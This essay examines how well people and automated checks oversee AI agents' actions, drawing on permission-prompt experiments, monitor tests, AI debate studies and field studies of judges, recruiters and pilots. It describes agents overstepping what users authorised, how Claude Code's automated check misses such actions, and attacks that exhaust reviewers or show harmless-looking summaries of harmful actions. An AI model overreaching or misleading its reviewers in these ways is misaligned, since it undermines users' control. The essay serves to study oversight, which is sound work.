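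Whether a person who sometimes answers wrongly still helps depends on what the agent asks about. GPT-5.2's scores on MCP-Atlas can illustrate this if we treat them as chances of success and assume that a wrong answer always leads to failure. On tasks with outcome-critical gaps, the model succeeds 14% of the time alone and 76% of the time with correct answers, so asking would improve its chances if the user were right more than about 18% of the time. On tasks with benign gaps, it succeeds 95% of the time alone, so a user who made any mistakes would probably leave it worse off.

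## Experiments on people asked to decide

In experiments, real people are less dependable than simulated users and approve many actions they should stop. How many they stop depends on what they are asked, how often they are asked, and whether they have information the system lacks.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve commands one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic switched most of its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it judges too risky. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this automated check with human review.

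A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approval did not run anything dangerous.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed.

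| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting these testers veto commands alongside the check would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of the others, so the two reviewers' mistakes overlapped more than chance would predict.

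Giving the testers the final decision would have been far worse. If the check had only flagged suspicious commands and the testers had answered as they did here, 800 of the 937 flagged commands would have run, though a warning would presumably have changed some of those answers.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's blocking rate stayed flat. Tiredness may not account for the whole decline, because Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor decided when to insert the command, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

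The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no stake in the code and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment mattered much. A developer whose own work was at risk might read more carefully. The published comparison leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers could only approve or reject, so their results don't show how well people choose between several courses of action.

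### Automation bias, fatigue and incomprehension

Automation bias may not explain all 910 approvals. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes this bias, in which people treat an AI's suggestions as strong guidelines and don't look for further information, and the opposite error, in which people dislike automation and ignore good advice.

But people can also approve a bad command because of approval fatigue. Somebody who has answered dozens of prompts may stop reading them, even if they don't particularly trust the agent. Fatigue could explain the decline from 17% to 5%, but hardly the 83% of dangerous commands that testers approved early on.

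A person may also read the prompt without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Asking less often would reduce fatigue but wouldn't solve this problem, which requires prompts that better describe what a command will do.

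The distinction also matters for a system that learns from its user's answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The robot in the off-switch game treats permission as evidence that an action is valuable. If the person has stopped reading the requests, their permission is not evidence of this, and a system that counts it will become more confident than it should.

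### The automated check on ambiguous requests

A reviewer can recognise a clearly dangerous command without knowing much about what the user wanted. In an ambiguous case, the command may be what the user asked for or a serious mistake. The automated check did much worse on such cases in an independent test.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the check, reported that it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. That is about 9 misses, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30% given sampling error alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

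Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built 128 scenarios in which a user asks Claude Code to do one of four tasks: delete old branches of a code repository, cancel computing jobs, restart faulty services or clear out stored files. The purpose is clear, but the request may be vague about which items to touch. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised, and an AI judge checked each of the agent's 253 changes against that rule.

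| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Actions the check evaluated | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The 81.0% has a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. A human reviewer agreed with the AI judge on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Turning the check on raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

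Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items close together. They also tested a version of the check from before August, which Anthropic has since revised. Still, the contrast with the 89% suggests that the check is good at detecting commands that almost nobody would want, but poor at identifying which of several plausible targets a particular user meant.

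No people reviewed actions in this test, so it can't show that a user would have done better. The user knows which job they meant, but can use that knowledge only if they read the prompt and it identifies the job in a way they recognise.

### Approving an assistant's everyday actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people on actions that are dangerous mainly because they go beyond the request. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. For example, the assistant might offer to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, or post publicly that the user was away.

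One group approved or rejected every action. In the second group, an AI model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant. The third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
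|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| AI filter, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, even though those who approved everything spent only about eight seconds on each action. Several differences could explain this. The prompts described actions in plain language, well over a third of the actions deserved a refusal, and nobody saw more than 18 prompts. Participants had also just answered questions about how they wanted an assistant to handle such actions. The 13.6% catch rate therefore applies to only one arrangement, and others can do better.

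Participants also responded to consequences, which the coding agents in earlier tests largely ignored. Of those who saw every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved the public post. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, because Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, and a traveller might be glad of the phone call.

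Under the formula for when a veto is worthwhile, a person who sees every action does well here. They block about 4.2 unrequested actions and refuse about 0.6 necessary ones, letting 94.1% of the necessary ones through. Ignoring the time it takes, review is worthwhile if an unrequested action does more than about a sixth as much harm as a necessary one does good. If only one action in a hundred were unrequested and people kept the same error rates, an unrequested action would have to do nearly ten times as much harm as a necessary one does good. In practice, people would probably also pay less attention.

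The AI filter flagged all 7 unrequested actions and only 3 of the 11 necessary ones for a person to decide on. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped every unrequested action but allowed only 8 necessary ones. When participants made the final decision, they completed 96.9% of the necessary actions, about 2.7 more each than blocking would have allowed, but they also let through about 3.2 unrequested ones each. Whether human review is better than blocking here depends on what the actions are.

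Standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action, and they then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Yan kept recruiting for this group after the random assignment had ended. After correction for multiple tests, the group's difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable, but its difference from the AI-filter group was not. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so their confidence is a poor guide to how well they were protected.

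### When a person and an AI do better together

Many more experiments have measured how people and AI systems perform together on tasks with a known answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, which pools the results of other studies, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They asked whether the combination outperformed the better of the two working alone, and expressed the difference as Hedges' $g$:

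$$g = J\,\frac{M_{\text{together}} - M_{\text{better alone}}}{S}$$

$M$ is the average score, $S$ is the standard deviation of scores and $J$ is a small correction for sample size. A $g$ of −0.5 would mean that the combination scored half a standard deviation lower.

People working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but on average they did worse than the stronger of the two working alone ($g = -0.23$). For tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of answers, the average for this second comparison was −0.27. The combination beat both when the person was the stronger of the two ($g = 0.46$), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was stronger ($g = -0.54$).

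One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and the same AI accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Suppose the AI is right with probability $a$, and the person overturns a share $r$ of its right answers and corrects a share $k$ of its wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is

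$$a(1-r) + (1-a)k,$$

which exceeds $a$ only if $k/r > a/(1-a)$. At 73% accuracy, the person has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95%, it is 19 times. With the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90%. With the reviews, they overturned at least 5% of its correct answers, and more if they also corrected some wrong ones.

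The pattern fits Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave an answer, made no significant difference.

These results come mostly from older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. By late October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.35$, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

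Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to establish anything. In the newer analysis, explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, a link not found in the earlier one. Crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, which is another reason not to assume that paid testers behave like people doing their own work.

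Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. Their automated method can also make mistakes. When an AI model from another company rechecked samples of 30 papers, its results matched 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers.

Despite the low average, people may still be worth involving in some decisions. The experiments measure performance on a goal the researchers chose, and give no credit for noticing that the goal is wrong. A user deciding whether "clean up" means archive or delete knows more than the AI about the question, as the bird-watchers did. A user judging whether an unfamiliar command is safe may know less than the AI, like the people reading hotel reviews.

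### Judging between two AI systems

People will sometimes have to settle questions that an AI understands better than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for such questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each system will expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

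*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed earlier evidence on whether debate helps judges. In 2022, short debates didn't help judges who couldn't read the whole text under discussion. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judges, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates in which the debaters had no extra information, judges didn't consistently do better than when they answered without a debate.

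Later experiments tested judges who started with firm opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about COVID-19 claims reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most participants would know little about. About half the participants began with the wrong general idea of the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. All participants answered a more specific question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

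| What the participant saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of vote are statistically significant, but they call for some caution. The percentages for a single judge correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. That sample is too small to clearly distinguish 57.6% from the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The debate group also started ten points lower than the group with one adviser, so it had more room to improve.

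Discussion among the judges after they had read the debate did not help (63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after). Combining separate answers worked better, perhaps because people who talk first tend to converge. Carro and colleagues observed this convergence in panels of AI judges, where a judge in the minority was far more likely to switch than one in the majority. In panels of identical models, judges that had been right switched more often than judges that had been wrong.

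Debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debate began, and after it they were much more accurate than the human judges. Debate may therefore improve a person's judgment and still leave it less accurate than that of an available AI model.

Human oversight could become less reliable as AI systems grow stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given difference in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which advisers, instead of competing, work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify.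 The method improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, especially when the judge was much weaker than the advisers.

### Advice that shapes the answer

A person's decision is a safeguard partly because it comes from outside the AI system. It is a weaker safeguard when everything the person knows about the choice comes from the AI asking for the decision, because the person can then adopt the AI's error. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a single adviser argued for each answer in separate runs, and people who heard only one side were no more accurate afterward than before.

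*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. Debate is supposed to favour the truth because a false position is harder to defend, but according to the paper, a debater convinced of something false could defend it as effectively as an opponent defends the truth. Similarly, an agent that has misread "clean up" as "delete" can mislead people by sincerely explaining that the user asked for deletion.

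Anthropic designed the automated check to guard against this. The check sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a plausible explanation could lead it to a bad decision. The check performed worse when Anthropic added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools. People who approve an agent's actions often see little besides the agent's own account.

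Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on anticipated attacks that would wear reviewers down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Designs that could improve the choice

Asking fewer questions is the most common proposal, and the decline over Anthropic's sessions supports it. But cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not improve people's choices in Yan's experiment, so asking fewer may help only when people would otherwise face dozens of prompts. It also requires a way to choose which questions to drop. If a filter passes only 19% of the unsafe actions to a person, as the automated check did in the ambiguous scenarios, and the person blocks 60% of those, they will stop about 11% of the total, which is no better than Anthropic's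 testers did when they reviewed every action.

Showing the options side by side should also help, but none of these experiments compares an approve-or-reject prompt with a list of options for the same decision. The closest evidence is that people improved after hearing two opposing arguments but not after hearing one. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single commands, though a plan gives them more to object to. Some products already let people do more than approve or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can hand control back to a person, who can then change the action's details or add missing information.

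The evidence is strongest for asking people about things they know and the system doesn't. A person and an AI together outperformed either alone when the person was better at the task, and studies that divided the work between them reported better results. An agent that has found three old branches should ask which one the user has finished with, and let an automated check determine whether the deletion command is technically safe. When the agent does need approval for an action, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that the prompt state the effect and whether the user can reverse it. The study also suggests letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single step, which would make a refusal more informative.

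When a decision affects several people, collecting their answers separately and then taking a vote looks better than having them confer first. Asking how confident they are may also help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61.3% of the people who had read a debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of the answers reached that level of confidence, so a system that required it would often have to take a reversible action instead.

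## Field studies of people who settle disagreements with machines

Judges, recruiters, child-protection workers and pilots often have a machine's recommendation in front of them when they make decisions. Their decisions have real consequences, which people in experiments seldom face for a wrong answer, and researchers can check months or years later how those decisions turned out. Most of the machines in these studies produced a score or a warning and left the action to a person, and none was an AI agent. But the studies still show whether people's final decisions were better than what the machine would have done alone.

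### Breast screening

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a panel decides if they disagree. This step, called arbitration, is a true human tie-break because the panel knows what both readings are. Some hospitals have added an AI to the process. According to *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, the ScreenTrustCAD study added one to the reading of mammograms at a Swedish hospital. A panel in such a programme may have to decide about an image that only the AI has flagged as suspicious.

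Panels have missed cancers when settling disagreements between human readers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined cancers found between screening rounds in a Swiss programme from 2010 to 2019. In 26.1% of these cases, radiologists had noticed something abnormal at the previous screening and discussed it at a consensus conference, compared with about 10% of all mammograms. They investigated 13.5% of the cases further without finding cancer, which implies that they cleared the other 12.6% after discussion, though the abnormality they discussed was not necessarily the later tumour. Panels also can't correct a mistake that both readers make, and nearly three-quarters of the cases never reached a conference because nobody had raised a concern.

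*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" in which an AI raises concerns that radiologists did not raise. If a radiologist judges a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI's score is above a threshold, the software shows a warning and marks the location. The radiologist can then change the assessment. The warning can't influence the radiologist's first judgement because it comes afterwards, whereas a permission prompt presents the machine's proposal from the start. The researchers recorded how often the AI triggered a warning, how often a radiologist saw it, and how often the radiologist accepted it. They followed the women for at least 200 days after screening, though a cancer that a radiologist wrongly dismissed could take longer to be discovered.

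An AI can also judge what people have already flagged, but somebody has to decide whether fewer false alarms are worth the additional missed cancers. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI to 2,257 past examinations in which human readers had recalled women for further tests. Dismissing the lesions the AI scored lowest would have prevented 30.1% of the false alarms, sparing about 600 women an unnecessary recall. It would also have lowered the share of cancers caught from 96.7% to 91.1%, a loss of about 17 malignant lesions, or one for every 35 women spared.

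All the women in the study had been recalled, so the data show which cancers the AI would have dismissed but not which ones it might have found among women the readers sent home.

### Bail decisions and unseen outcomes

The same gap in the data makes bail decisions hard to evaluate. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must wait in jail. Many courts give the judge a computer-generated risk score and a recommendation, which the judge may override. When a judge releases someone against the recommendation, researchers can see whether that person comes to court and avoids a new arrest, but they can't see what a detained defendant would have done if released.

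*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing a court date and being arrested again, and recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 on the second. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. By law, judges could consider only these two risks, so they and the tool had the same goal.

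Suppose the tool would release 100 people. A judge releases 90 of them, 12 of whom commit misconduct, and detains the other ten. Because we can't observe what those ten would have done if released, the tool's misconduct rate could be anywhere from 12%, if none of them would have committed misconduct, to 22%, if all of them would have. Using only such best and worst cases, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

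They also had to separate a judge's skill from leniency, since a stricter judge may have less misconduct simply because fewer people go free. Their measure for judge $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}.$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released. $M_{s(j)}$ is what the rate would have been if the judge had released the same share of defendants by following the tool's ranking, starting with those at lowest risk. A judge who releases fewer people than the tool recommends, but ranks them as the tool does, has a $\Delta_j$ of zero. A positive value means the judge's ranking led to more misconduct than the tool's would have.

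A judge's misconduct rate is in the court records, but the tool's rate has to be estimated. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random on a given shift, so the judges see similar people but release different shares of them. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share that judge released, fitted a line, and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people judges detained. This estimate was 13.8% for the defendants the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating this for different score cutoffs gave the tool's estimated rate at every level of leniency.

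By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

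The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, which is about 13.2 cases per 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would have led to more misconduct overall, an estimated 14.7 cases per 100 defendants, even though the misconduct rate among those released would have been lower.

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and had similar experience and political affiliations. Former police officers, however, were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group of likely high performers. The main difference seems to be how judges used information the tool ignored, such as notes about homelessness or mental illness. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others put more weight on race and other demographic factors. The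 weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

A judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise. A court could in principle give more freedom to judges whose overrides have worked well, but it would need many cases, because most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rely on.

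The 90% figure depends on how far the researchers extended their lines, but a more cautious method that went only as far as the most lenient judge still put at least 87% of judges below the tool. The 90% figure also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. A judge who quietly considered a defendant's job or children would look unskilled, even if some people would approve of the decision. The setting also put human judgement at a disadvantage. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the report.

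Judges may also follow a recommendation without believing it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that judges suffer less for a mistake if they followed a recommendation, because they can share the blame. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. People may likewise approve an AI agent's proposal so that they can share the blame if it is wrong, and in the records their approval would look like trust.

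### Hiring against a test

Hiring data have a similar gap, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of routine service work and introduced an online test at different times in different places. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers measured success mainly by how long new workers stayed. The typical worker spent the first weeks in paid training and left after about three months, so turnover was a serious problem for these firms.

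The test made hiring better, with workers staying about 25% longer after its introduction. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at what happened when managers went against it. For each group of applicants, they calculated an exception rate:

$$\frac{Y_h G_n + R_h (G_n + Y_n)}{\text{largest possible number of exceptions}}$$

$G$, $Y$ and $R$ are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, and the subscripts $h$ and $n$ mark those the manager hired and did not hire. Suppose 10 greens and 5 yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The manager hired that yellow ahead of eight greens, which counts as 8 exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have counted as 30, the maximum, so the exception rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average exception rate was 22%.

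Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired workers who left sooner. Among managers at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures about 6% shorter. Locations where managers made more exceptions also gained less from the introduction of the test. These results suggest that managers did not override the test only when they knew something it had missed, because those who overrode it more often should then have hired better workers.

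Hoffman and colleagues could fill in some of the missing outcomes because managers sometimes passed over an applicant one month and hired them later. Greens who were passed over for yellows and hired later stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, a difference too small to be sure of. The contrast with reds was clearer, as greens passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed about 12% longer.

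The records don't include job offers, so a yellow hired because every green turned the job down would look like an override. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers might also have accepted somewhat shorter tenure to get more productive workers, but in the six firms with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people.

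This evidence is weaker than the bail study's in one way, because the firms did not assign discretion at random. Managers who often overrode the test may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The jobs were also simple, and the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that some managers may have useful private information, and that a manager's judgement may be worth more when the job is complex.

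### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The most encouraging case comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers noticed danger that a faulty tool had scored too low. When someone calls to report possible neglect or abuse, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave these workers a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will be reported again or will have to leave home. When the risk of leaving home is high enough, the tool adds a "mandatory" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

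Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes received a zero where a family's record contained something else, so some scores were wrong, though most were correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the ones the workers saw. The accident let them study errors that an ethics board would probably not let researchers plant in real child-abuse cases.

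| What the worker saw | Sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |

If workers had simply followed the score, the first two rows would have been the same. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, workers also sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw, even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

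Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They sent 57% of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation, only 9 percentage points below the rate for all cases with the label. For lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear sign that workers discounted overestimates. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some workers from closing a case, and they probably saw an unnecessary investigation as a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

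Some evidence suggests that the workers were right about the underestimated cases. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among cases with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers accepted more than half of those that the tool had underestimated, but only 15% of the others. Like the bail records, however, this evidence is incomplete, because no investigation followed when a worker closed a case.

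Besides the score, the call workers had what the caller had told them and the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct when the tool was reading zeros. They had made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it. They could judge from a family's history that it was in more trouble than the score suggested, even if they didn't realise that the tool was faulty.

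De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job after a tool arrives will develop the same skill. They also note that the tool showed only a number, with no explanation. A list of its inputs might have helped workers spot the zeros, but it might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records.

These results show that people can compensate for a broken tool, but not that they would do better than a working one. The tool did help the workers. After its introduction, they still sent around 45% of cases for investigation, but the share of investigated cases that social workers accepted for services rose from 18% to 21%.

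### Opposite orders in the air

Unlike a hotline worker, who has time to open a file, a pilot may have only seconds to choose between two orders. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If two aircraft get too close, the system warns both crews, then gives them coordinated orders so that one climbs while the other descends. Meanwhile, an air traffic controller, who is also responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, may give their own order.

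On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, used recordings to reconstruct the last minute before they collided in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | The system warns both crews of nearby traffic |
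| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The system orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews begin to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | The system orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

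All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the conflict. The copilot pointed out that the system was ordering a climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The collision came 36 seconds after the order to climb. In his second message, the controller made matters worse by telling the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

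One crew obeyed the system and the other obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. If the Tupolev's crew had followed the system too, the Tupolev would have climbed while the other aircraft descended. The investigators also found causes outside the cockpits. The controller had noticed the danger too late, and his employer had for years tolerated having only one controller at work during quiet periods at night.

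A letter from ICAO (2002), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, cites training objectives from 1997 that already called for pilots with conflicting orders to follow the system. It also cites a rule that controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot has reported following the system. But at Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported this only 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU found that the regulations as a whole were incomplete and partly contradictory.

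In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require crews to respond at once to instructions from the aircraft's collision avoidance system, even when a controller's instructions conflict with them (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). According to FlightGlobal, this is because the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

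EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, describes a case in which crews followed the new rule (2007). A controller told one aircraft to descend towards another, then tried to correct this by telling the lower one to climb immediately. The system ordered the lower aircraft to descend and the upper one to climb. Both crews obeyed the system, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically.

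Like the rankings of instructions that AI companies give their language models, this rule settles a conflict before it arises. It has advantages that most such rankings lack, because the system has only one purpose, has better information for that purpose than the controller, and coordinates its orders with the other aircraft. A single successful case doesn't show how often the rule prevents accidents, but a crew probably couldn't reliably choose the better order in half a minute.

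### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

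Most of the judges and managers in these studies already had the power to override a score, and on average they used it badly. An organisation could therefore give its staff every power that Article 14 lists and still get worse decisions than the machine would have made alone. To find out whether this was happening, it would have to compare the outcomes of staff overrides with what the machine recommended.

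### How far these cases apply to AI agents

The bail and hiring studies measure how well people predict outcomes, such as whether a defendant will return to court. They have little bearing on ambiguous requests such as "clean up my Gmail", where the question is what the user wants. The judges' poor record is more relevant when an agent or an automated check warns that a command is dangerous and the user is inclined to run it anyway. This distinction is consistent with the laboratory finding that people add most when they are better than the AI at the task.

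The hotline workers' success depended on records that they could read for themselves. A user approving a deletion is in a similar position only if they can open the folder rather than just read the agent's summary. Users may also lack the experience to judge what they see. Someone who has always left their filing to an agent may not know what a normal folder looks like, just as a call worker who has always had a score may never learn to work without one.

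The jobs in these studies also differ from approving an agent's actions. A bail judge makes one decision about each defendant, under a law that names a single goal. An agent's user may face dozens of prompts in an afternoon, with different goals and very different stakes. Judges and call workers also have training and answer to an employer or the public, whereas anyone can supervise an agent.

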